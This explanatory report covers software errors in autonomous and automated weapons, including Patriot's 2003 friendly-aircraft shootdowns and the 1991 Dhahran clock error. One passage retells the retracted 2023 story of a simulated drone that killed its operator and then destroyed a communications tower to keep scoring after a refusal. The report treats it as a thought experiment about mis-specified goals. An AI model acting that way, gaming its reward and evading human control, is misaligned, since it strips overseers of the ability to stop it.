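# Software errors and cyber vulnerabilities in autonomous weapons

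## What the software in an autonomous weapon does and what counts as failure

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Some air-defence guns do this when their crews switch them to automatic fire. So do a few of the newest drones and some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft with a warhead that circle an area until a target appears. Software does the work that a gunner or pilot would otherwise do, and when something goes wrong the weapon can kill civilians or its owner's troops. This worry predates the current wave of artificial intelligence. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried one of the most automated air-defence systems of its day, shot down an Iranian airliner. A more recent case is the autonomous drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

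### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from detection to impact or abort. For example, an army might send out a loitering munition to destroy rocket-launcher trucks. Before launch, while there is still time to think without hurry, a person loads the mission data: the boundaries of the search area, a time limit, the kinds of vehicle to attack, and how high the software's confidence must be before it attacks one.

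The first step, sensing, produces a stream of time-stamped measurements. A camera captures about thirty images a second, each stored as a grid of numbers, while a satellite receiver and motion sensors measure the munition's position, speed and tilt. If the radio link holds, an operator can watch the same video and notice that the lens is dirty or the position is plainly wrong.

The tracking software uses those measurements to work out which detections in successive frames are the same object. It predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, matches new detections to the predictions, and corrects its estimates. The result is a track, a numbered record of an object's position, speed and heading, with a margin of uncertainty. An operator can delete a track or mark one by hand.

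Classification software takes the patch of image around each track, often along with the object's speed and route, and returns a label with a score, such as "launcher truck, 0.96". Many newer weapons use a learned recogniser for this, which is a program, usually a neural network, trained on labelled examples. Air-defence systems add identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. An aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily hostile. A person can overrule the label, provided the screen also shows the image.

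The decision step may be the simplest code in the weapon. It compares each candidate's label, score and position with the mission data, ranks the candidates if there are several, and issues a command to attack, keep searching or request the operator's approval. The main difference between an autonomous weapon and one under an operator's control is that the autonomous weapon's software can issue the attack command without that approval.

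Guidance software then uses the track and the munition's own motion to compute a course that meets the target, and sends commands to the fins and motor many times a second. At the end, the fuze, which sets off the warhead, senses distance or contact and checks its arming conditions. If the camera loses the track, a well-designed munition breaks off the attack and either resumes the search or destroys itself somewhere harmless.

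An operator with an abort button has very little time in this last phase. Suppose the munition dives at 50 metres a second from 500 metres away, so it will hit in ten seconds. The video arrives a second late, the operator needs five seconds to realise that the truck is a bus, and the abort command takes another second to reach the munition. The munition turns away 150 metres from the bus, but if the operator had hesitated for four more seconds, the abort would have come too late.

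Each step passes on its conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. The decision code receives "launcher truck, 0.96" without the image, and the guidance code may receive a position without a label. An early mistake therefore passes through the later steps unchanged, even if they all work perfectly.

### Where operator control ends

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguished three roles for the operator. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless the operator halts it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can supervise it and step in. Scharre measured danger by the time between the start of a failure and when somebody can correct it, because that interval limits how much damage the weapon can do.

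The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and home in on targets by itself, but it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The same munition is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it after three particular trucks and autonomous when an operator sends it after any truck of a given make.

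The directive's 2023 text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and, for many systems, senior review. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, corrected the common belief that the directive did so in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

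That text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but a search in early December found no revised text, so this report uses the January 2023 wording.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that other governments do not share the US definition and that no definition has international agreement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, made a similar complaint about the US debate. Part of the disagreement is over the verb "select". Heather Roff, a researcher interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, asked whether it means anything more than "detect".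 The 2023 glossary equates target selection with the "identification" of a target for engagement. This leaves the question largely open, because classifying a truck and deciding to attack it are separate steps and "identification" could mean either. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in 2011, when it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* treats this as close to a demand for general artificial intelligence, and on that reading almost nothing in service would qualify.

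*Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover not only the munition but also the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs groups of drones. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had already warned that a definition which begins at launch may be too narrow once planning software helps to choose targets beforehand. Whatever the legal definition, anyone tracing the cause of a death needs the broader one, because a munition can fly flawlessly to the wrong coordinates when a program at headquarters chose them.

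Most weapons in use can still be placed on the range from operator control to autonomy, though some move along it when the operator changes modes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells and fits more than one US definition depending on its mode. It is semi-autonomous when the crew must choose each target, and autonomous under supervision when it fires by itself while the crew watches.

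Loitering munitions can also be autonomous or not. CFR's *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* explained that one is not autonomous if it waits for the right moment to hit a target a person has already chosen. Israel's Harpy, which searches for radars, is harder to classify. Its operators usually give it a specific objective, but it can circle for up to two and a half hours, and WJLTA's *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021) places it between the upper levels of autonomy. If the operator has named only a type of radar, the Harpy is autonomous under the US definition.

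Human operators still do most of the work of controlling most drones in Ukraine. According to Bondar and Mande, hitting a target with one drone that a pilot flies by video takes three to six people. Target recognition and navigation aids are already routine there, but a drone is still semi-autonomous if the pilot picks the target and software flies the last stretch. Russia's V2U is much more autonomous. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though the V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if the standard for autonomy differs between them. A drone that picks and strikes a target unaided meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon even if it cannot plan its own route or choose its method of attack.

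### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though in everyday speech people use the words interchangeably. A fault is a defect in the design, code or data. An error is a wrong value or state inside the running system, which a fault produces under certain conditions. A failure occurs when the system's external behaviour is wrong.

Suppose the tracking code in our munition attaches a label to a track number and never checks the label again. This flaw in the code is a fault, and for months it has no effect. Then a bus overtakes a launcher truck, the program swaps the two track numbers, and the record for the bus now reads "launcher truck". The incorrect record is an error. It does no harm if the bus drives out of the search area, but if the munition dives on the bus, the weapon has failed.

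The Department of Defense defines failure more loosely, as any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality or any inability "to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. It wants to prevent "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. It defines minimising failure as reducing such engagements to acceptable levels, rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

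UNIDIR adopted an earlier version of this wording and added that a failed weapon may keep working "in a very altered way". This is usually worse than stopping altogether, which makes a munition a dud. For Scharre, a system has failed when it no longer behaves as its operator intends, even if its specification allows the behaviour.

### Software that meets every requirement

A requirement is a statement of what the system must do or must never do. Engineers write requirements before the code and judge the code against them. The same munition, with its tracking fault repaired, might have four requirements. It must attack only vehicles that the recogniser labels as launcher trucks with a score of at least 0.95, only inside the area the commander drew, and only within two hours of launch. It must also break off the attack if the camera loses the track.

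An hour after launch, friendly infantry capture a launcher and start driving it back to their own lines. The munition finds the truck and correctly labels it a launcher, with a score of 0.98. The truck is inside the area, the clock shows 70 minutes and the track holds, so the munition attacks and kills everyone in the cab. This is fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake, but engineers who replay the logs will find that the munition met every requirement.

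Verification means checking that the software meets its requirements, and this weapon would pass. Validation means checking that the requirements are right for the real use. It should have caught the problem, because it required someone to ask who might be in a launcher by the time the munition arrived. The weapon met its specification but failed by Scharre's standard, because no operator wanted to kill those soldiers.

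The same case shows the difference between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a system meets its requirements for a given time or number of uses. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. If the mission were repeated a hundred times under the same conditions, the munition would kill the same soldiers every time, so it is perfectly reliable but unsafe. A munition whose motor often fails to start is unreliable, but it hurts nobody while it sits on the launch rail. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are system states that, together with certain outside conditions, lead to unintended death, injury or damage. Here the hazard is an armed munition searching with hour-old information, and the outside condition is a change in who holds the truck.

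Security is protection against deliberate interference. If an enemy broke into the radio link and moved the boundary of the search area, the munition could kill people outside the area the commander drew. That would break a requirement, even though the code still compared position with boundary as its programmers intended. The White House memorandum's list of definitions includes reliability, robustness and controllability (the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action), but not safety. The munition that killed the infantry in the captured launcher would meet the memorandum's definition of reliability.

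### Why a whole fleet can fail at once

Hardware parts that left the factory in good order break one by one, at different times, as bearings grind down and batteries lose charge. Software doesn't wear out. A software fault is there from the day somebody wrote it or introduced it in an update, and it produces an error only when certain inputs arrive. Some programs go wrong only after many hours of running, because small rounding errors add up, but the fault was there when the program started. A thousand good missions therefore show that the software handles the inputs it received on those missions, but they are much weaker evidence that it will handle inputs it hasn't yet received.

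Copying makes this worse, because every munition with the same software version has the same faults, and every copy of a learned recogniser has the same blind spots. Suppose an army launches twenty munitions per mission. If each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of a jammed fin, the army loses one munition every five missions on average, and the chance that all twenty jam together is 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. Now suppose the fins are sound, but low sun on a wet road makes the recogniser misread buses, and the whole group meets this light on one mission in a hundred. The average is still one failure every five missions, but all twenty munitions fail on the same mission. A backup computer running the same program doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake.

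Scharre warned that an autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that if others of its type shared the flaw, an army could face "mass fratricide". He based this argument on how such systems behave rather than on a record of accidents, and wrote in the same paper that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Real munitions fly over different ground and receive different inputs, which spreads failures out. But an enemy who discovers what triggers the flaw can try to trigger it in all of them at once.

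Unintended deaths can come about by several routes, often more than one at a time:

- A requirement is missing or wrong, and the software does exactly what its authors asked.
- An algorithm or a line of code computes the wrong result.
- A learned recogniser takes a civilian, or a friendly soldier, for a target.
- Operators misread what the display shows, or use the weapon in conditions its designers never intended.
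- Testing misses a fault that was there all along.
- An adversary alters the software, jams its links or feeds it false signals.

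## Requirements that are missing or wrong

The requirements for the munition that killed the infantry in the captured launcher did not account for the possibility that a launcher might be captured. This kind of error occurs before anyone writes the weapon's software.

### From a need to a line of code

An air-defence battery consists of a radar, some missile launchers and a crew in a control van. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio waves that the radar emits, so the army that owns the battery needs it to be able to defend itself against them. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*, a tutorial, calls an informal need like this a goal. Engineers have to turn the goal into something a programmer can use.

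A radar measures a track's position and motion, so the requirement has to describe a missile in those terms. In a hypothetical requirement, the software classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile if it flies faster than 200 metres a second, descends at more than three degrees, points within ten degrees of the battery and does not answer an IFF query. A programmer could write this as four comparisons joined by "and", perhaps in ten minutes. When all four conditions hold, a missile symbol appears on the crew's screen.

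Suppose a friendly jet is returning to an airfield behind the battery at 230 metres a second, in a four-degree descent, with a broken transponder (the radio that answers IFF queries). It meets all four conditions, so the software shows it to the crew as a missile. The error is in the requirement, which the code implements correctly.

The requirement could have gone wrong in several ways. It may omit a condition. A missile can't cruise level for half an hour, so a rule that used the track's history would have excluded the jet. It may falsely assume that friendly aircraft always answer. Its limits may suit another threat, because an author who wanted to catch every anti-radiation missile on the world market would set them wide, even if the enemy in this war owns only one or two types. The rule may also depend on another system without mentioning it. The battery can't query aircraft properly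 unless its headquarters sends it the current codes, and the requirement doesn't cover days when the link to headquarters is down.

Engineers have long known to look for gaps of this last kind. In *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues ask whether a specification covers an expected input that does not arrive, and how long the software should wait for it. The invented requirement covers a missing IFF answer, but dangerously, because it treats the lack of an answer as evidence of a missile.

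### The drone that supposedly killed its operator

The best-known story of an omitted condition in a weapon describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, when the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator because the refusal kept it from earning points. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

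The society's write-up of the talk spread worldwide in early June, often as news of a real test. Within days Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one.

The story illustrates a badly specified goal reasonably well. The drone earns points for destroying sites, but nothing requires it to obey when the operator refuses a strike. The fix in the story blocks one way of getting around a refusal and leaves others open. But the story is not evidence that any drone has behaved like this, or that one trained this way would. A simulated drone can attack an operator or a tower only if somebody has built them into the simulation as things it can hit, and has made the orders stop when they are gone. It would take an experiment to find out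 how often training would then lead to such an attack, and the Air Force did not run one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The invented rule for anti-radiation missiles resembles a real one for Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

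At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado GR4A, the second of a pair returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They fired, within their rules of engagement, and hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Board of Inquiry's findings, records that both crew members died instantly. The Register (2004) named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

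Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody died. About a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White (named in a second Register article, 2004). The software had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

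*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's twelve engagements in the war. But in the F-16 incident, Patriot was the target and did not fire. The Defense Science Board's figures show nine engagements of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so two of the eleven were wrong.

Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF answer. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the system's analysis included the Tornado's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, and the fact that it was flying in a pair. The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on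 what Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's failure to answer IFF queries, which counted against it, began with a problem on the aircraft. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the crew, who had checked their switches, had no way of knowing. Mode 1 might still have identified the aircraft as friendly, if the fault had left it working, but the battery didn't have the codes.

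The battery probably lacked them because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The term does not indicate whether a person or a program decides to fire. The Board believed that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

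The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks that would overwhelm people. In the Tornado's case, the software classified the track and the crew launched the missile. Under the US definitions, that engagement was closer to semi-autonomous than autonomous, but the crew had only about a minute to question the classification. The Cove gives the time from classification to impact as three minutes. That interval includes the missile's flight, which probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

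The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises covered generic threats and included little on Iraqi ones or false alarms. The Board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Board listed eight contributory factors and did not rank them. Most fall fairly clearly into one kind or another:

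| Factor | What went wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Limits wide enough for missiles from all over the world | Wrong software requirement |
| Rules of engagement | Too weak to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft | Wrong rule for people |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Training |
| Battery cut off from headquarters | Communications equipment had not arrived | Deployment |
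| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes | Missing data; dependence on another system |
| The Tornado's IFF | Probable power failure without a cockpit warning | Hardware fault; incomplete warning requirement |
| Routes and airspace control | Procedures took no account of where the Patriots could shoot | Planning |
| Instructions to aircrew | Misleading guidance on flying without IFF | Documentation |

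Only the criteria are plainly a software requirement error, and they were not the sole cause. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, and a more patient crew would probably have seen the label change. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reported that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence. But transponders do fail, and Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises. A rule that can classify a friendly aircraft as a missile when its transponder fails needs correcting, even if transponders become more reliable.

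Such a rule was especially dangerous in Iraq because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same software would average one false alarm in ten such wars. A crew would be right to trust every alarm in that war, but doing so in Iraq would lead it to shoot down friendly aircraft.

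Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements against ballistic missiles, and probably in the ninth. It did its assigned job but also killed three allied airmen. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### How often requirements are at fault

The best figures on how often this kind of error occurs come from spacecraft. In the NASA study *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, Prokop (2023) collected 47 incidents since 1962 in which software behaved unexpectedly and different code could have changed the outcome. Twenty-four involved spacecraft, eight launch vehicles, seven aircraft and two missiles. The other six were medical or commercial. Prokop recorded whether the software gave wrong output or none, whether a reboot would have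 helped, where the error arose, whether extra code would have averted it, and whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen it.

The software gave wrong output in 41 of the 47 incidents and stopped in the other six. A reboot would have fixed only four. The error was in code or logic in 62 per cent of cases, in configuration data in 15 per cent, in sensor input in another 15 per cent and in operators' commands in 9 per cent. In 17 incidents, or 36 per cent, the necessary code had never been written. (The study's abstract gives 30 per cent, but its table and conclusions support 36.) One example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose design did not allow for false readings from a single faulty sensor; 346 people died in two crashes. Prokop judged that nine of the incidents, including the 737 MAX, could not reasonably have been foreseen, but called these judgements highly subjective.

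Prokop later extended the list to 55 incidents in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. The share with missing code rose to 40 per cent. Only ten incidents were programming mistakes in the usual sense, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system.

Missing code isn't quite the same as a missing requirement. In 2007 a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications as they crossed the 180th meridian, and the pilots had to follow their tankers back to Hawaii. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement to consider the International Date Line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem. Prokop thinks requirements in practice are much less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors. The category of missing code also doesn't neatly cover wrong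 requirements, such as Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were in the software but were far too broad.

*Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) studies software errors found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, when engineers could still fix them. Voyager had 87 errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, and Galileo had 122. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

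About half the faults (52 per cent on Voyager, 47 per cent on Galileo) were in functions that existed but didn't do what the requirements called for. In other cases the programmers had left out an operation, often a check that an input was plausible. Some faults were in how components worked together. Others were wrong values in a condition or limit, and these had a 73 per cent chance of being safety-related. Patriot's over-broad criteria were similar to these wrong values, but the mistake came a stage earlier, in choosing what to look for.

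Most of the faults other than those between components began when somebody failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that began this way. That figure covers only this subset, not all 209 errors.

None of these percentages is a rate for weapons. Prokop's teams collected incidents that had left good public records, and did not count the flights on which nothing went wrong. Their list includes the Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991, which Prokop did not attribute to missing code, but omits both 2003 shootdowns and the Vincennes. Lutz studied two robotic spacecraft, whose designers had no enemy to contend with. An enemy changes the conditions a weapon must handle by buying new missiles, disguising trucks and abandoning launchers for others to drive away. Requirements therefore probably account for a larger share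 of the problems in weapons, but that is a guess.

Official inquiries make it hard to do more than guess at the role of requirement errors. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher at MIT, found that several reports on spacecraft accidents implicated the software but did not examine how it was developed. Ding found the same gap in military reports. The 153-page official account of the Vincennes shootdown never mentions RCA, the company that built the ship's combat system. If investigators examine only what the operators did, they will record a requirement error as an operator's mistake.

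Lutz's findings about people apply to weapons better than the percentages do. Faults between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. The people who build a weapon's software are usually even further from the people who use it, because the programmers work for a contractor and the users are soldiers or sailors who may first see the system years after its requirements were written.

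### Do accidents begin with the way armies buy software?

US defence software has traditionally followed a "waterfall" model, in which a contractor writes the requirements, designs, codes, tests and delivers, in that order. Operators have little say until the tests, when changing the basic design has become slow and expensive. Ding, a political scientist, bases a general explanation of military accidents on this late involvement. Ding calls this explanation software development lifecycle theory and describes three pathways from late involvement to accidents.

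Missing or wrong requirements can lead to a confusing interface. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades working on the Patriot missile system, told Ding that an insect could change the settings on one early version by landing on it. The Army fielded that version anyway because it had already spent the money.

A weakness can also go undiscovered because the developers don't know how people will use the system. At Dhahran, specialists knew of a timing error but discounted the possibility that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

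In the last pathway, people find a hazard but leave it in place because it is too late to redesign the system. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training. The Defense Science Board remained "puzzled" that there had never been enough support to fix the known failings of Mode 4 properly.

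Ding contrasts this account with two older ones. One is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that they have so little slack that a small problem grows before anyone understands it. Tightly coupled systems need central control, while complex ones need people on the spot who are free to improvise, and no organisation can fully provide both.

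Supporters of high reliability theory are more hopeful. They studied organisations with excellent records in dangerous work, including the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. They credit those records to habits such as learning from small failures, deferring to whoever knows most, and letting authority move between the centre and the front line. Ding objects that people who apply either theory to military software begin their analysis only when a system enters service. By then, according to one study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites, engineers have made 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety.

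Each theory helps explain the 2003 shootdowns. The loss of White's F/A-18 fits normal accident theory best. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like ballistic missiles. This could happen even if each radar worked properly. Even so, a requirement to test neighbouring batteries together might have exposed the problem. The loss of the Tornado fits the theory less well, because both the IFF trouble and the misclassification were known before the war.

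The crews' inexperience and their trust in the label on the screen are central to an explanation based on high reliability theory. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the label. The British Board's finding weakens that reply. If a delay would probably have changed the classification, a crew with different training had a real chance of saving the Tornado with the same software.

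Earlier consultation with operators might not have fixed the criteria either. Ding suggests that it could have alerted the designers to the need for algorithms that the Army could adapt to the missiles in a given theatre. That is possible, but the Army had also trained its crews on generic threats, so operators consulted in the 1990s might have endorsed the same broad limits. In March 2003, the battery needed tighter criteria for Iraq and someone assigned to load them.

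Ding examines three accidents (the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot incidents and the 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain) and one success, the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force had 17 days to fly out more than 120,000 people, and it scheduled arrivals and departures with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit. Kessel Run developed the tool in short cycles, with frequent testing and feedback from users. It replaced a programme that had begun with a contract to Lockheed Martin in 2006 and still had little contact with users a decade later.

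The evacuation involved 2,627 flights, more than the tool's designers had allowed for, and the software began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the engineers had made several repairs, testing them first in a separate copy of the software while liaison officers relayed what the air operations centre needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, said such repairs would have been impossible if users had first seen the software on the day of delivery.

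This is good evidence that a team in close contact with its users can repair software quickly, but it is weaker evidence about accidents and hardly any about weapons. The tool planned flights, and by Ding's account the likely harm from a mistake was an aircraft without a tanker, forced to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. Ding also acknowledges that the evidence comes from one mission rather than years of operation, and that continuous releases without fixed requirements may be unsuitable for something like nuclear command and control. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty, because every quick repair changes the software that earlier tests examined, and a mistake in the repair can kill someone before the next repair arrives.

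The choice of cases limits what they can show about causes. Ding picked the three accidents partly because other scholars had used them to illustrate the rival theories. This makes them a tough test of the competing explanations, and the documents show that developers or buyers did not act on specific warnings. But the waterfall model was normal in US defence software, so it also produced systems that went for years without a disaster. The same development process lay behind Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles and its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Three failures and a success can show that late user involvement contributed to particular accidents, but not how much it raises the risk.

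To measure that, someone would have to compare similar systems developed in both ways, over the same number of operating hours under comparable conditions. Ding notes that the US military is moving major combat systems, including the Navy's Aegis, to continuous development. If the Navy keeps good records of near misses as well as accidents, researchers may eventually be able to compare one weapon system before and after the change.

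## Errors in algorithms and code

Software can also fail when its programmers understood the requirements. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. The main public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the congressional audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO staff checked the Army's explanation against the program's code.

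### A small error in the clock

When Patriot's radar found an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed echoes only from a region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud.

Patriot's prediction required time in seconds, but its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program multiplied the count by 1/10. Computers store numbers in binary, in which the digits of 1/10 repeat forever (0.000110011001100...), as those of 1/3 do in decimal. Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, held only 24 bits, and the program cut the digits off after the 23rd binary place, making the stored value about 0.000000095 too small.

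That error recurred with every tick. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million ticks, and 3.6 million times 0.0000000954 is about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

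The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, although GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or roughly 1,680 metres a second. At the lower speed, the gate would shift about 575 metres after 100 hours, which is still far too much. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours and implies a gate about 275 metres long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was searching at least about two gate lengths from the Scud.

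The battery found nothing in the gate and did not fire. If the same error occurred in a munition tracking a truck along a busy road, the misplaced gate might contain another vehicle.

### Why the error did not cancel

Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that the slow clock cannot be the whole explanation. A tracker uses the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are too low by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. Over one second, that error is one microsecond, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

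Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made further inquiries and found the missing part of the explanation. The tracking software was about 20 years old. When programmers adapted it to fast ballistic missiles, they added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but they left it out of some. The program therefore subtracted a slightly low time from an accurate one.

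Suppose the first pulse came exactly 100 hours after the computer started and the second came one second later. If the program converted both times with the old method, it would compute 360,000.6567 minus 359,999.6567, which is one second to within a microsecond. If it used the new routine for only the second pulse, it would compute 360,001.0000 minus 359,999.6567, or 1.3433 seconds. The predicted position would be about a third of a second too far along the Scud's path.

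If Skeel is right, using the old conversion everywhere would have been harmless, and the error became dangerous when programmers corrected only part of the code. GAO does not mention the partial correction, and Skeel does not say who described it. But Skeel's account, unlike GAO's, explains why an error in the total running time affected a calculation that depends on the time between pulses.

### The late patch

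The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had declined to do this because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Its engineers confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February.

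Officials at the Patriot project office did not treat the clock error as urgent. Patriot's designers had expected it to fight aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection, and officials assumed that other crews were not running it for eight hours or more at a time. Nobody used the Israeli data to calculate when the system would stop tracking, although a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours implies a 50 per cent shift after 20 hours. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

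The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), a Seattle Times article that drew on internal Army documents, reports that the tape had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right, since the tape still had to travel to each battery. The article also reports that technicians had sent operators no alert. That conflicts with GAO's account of the 21 February message, although that warning was of little use to crews because it did not specify a number of hours.

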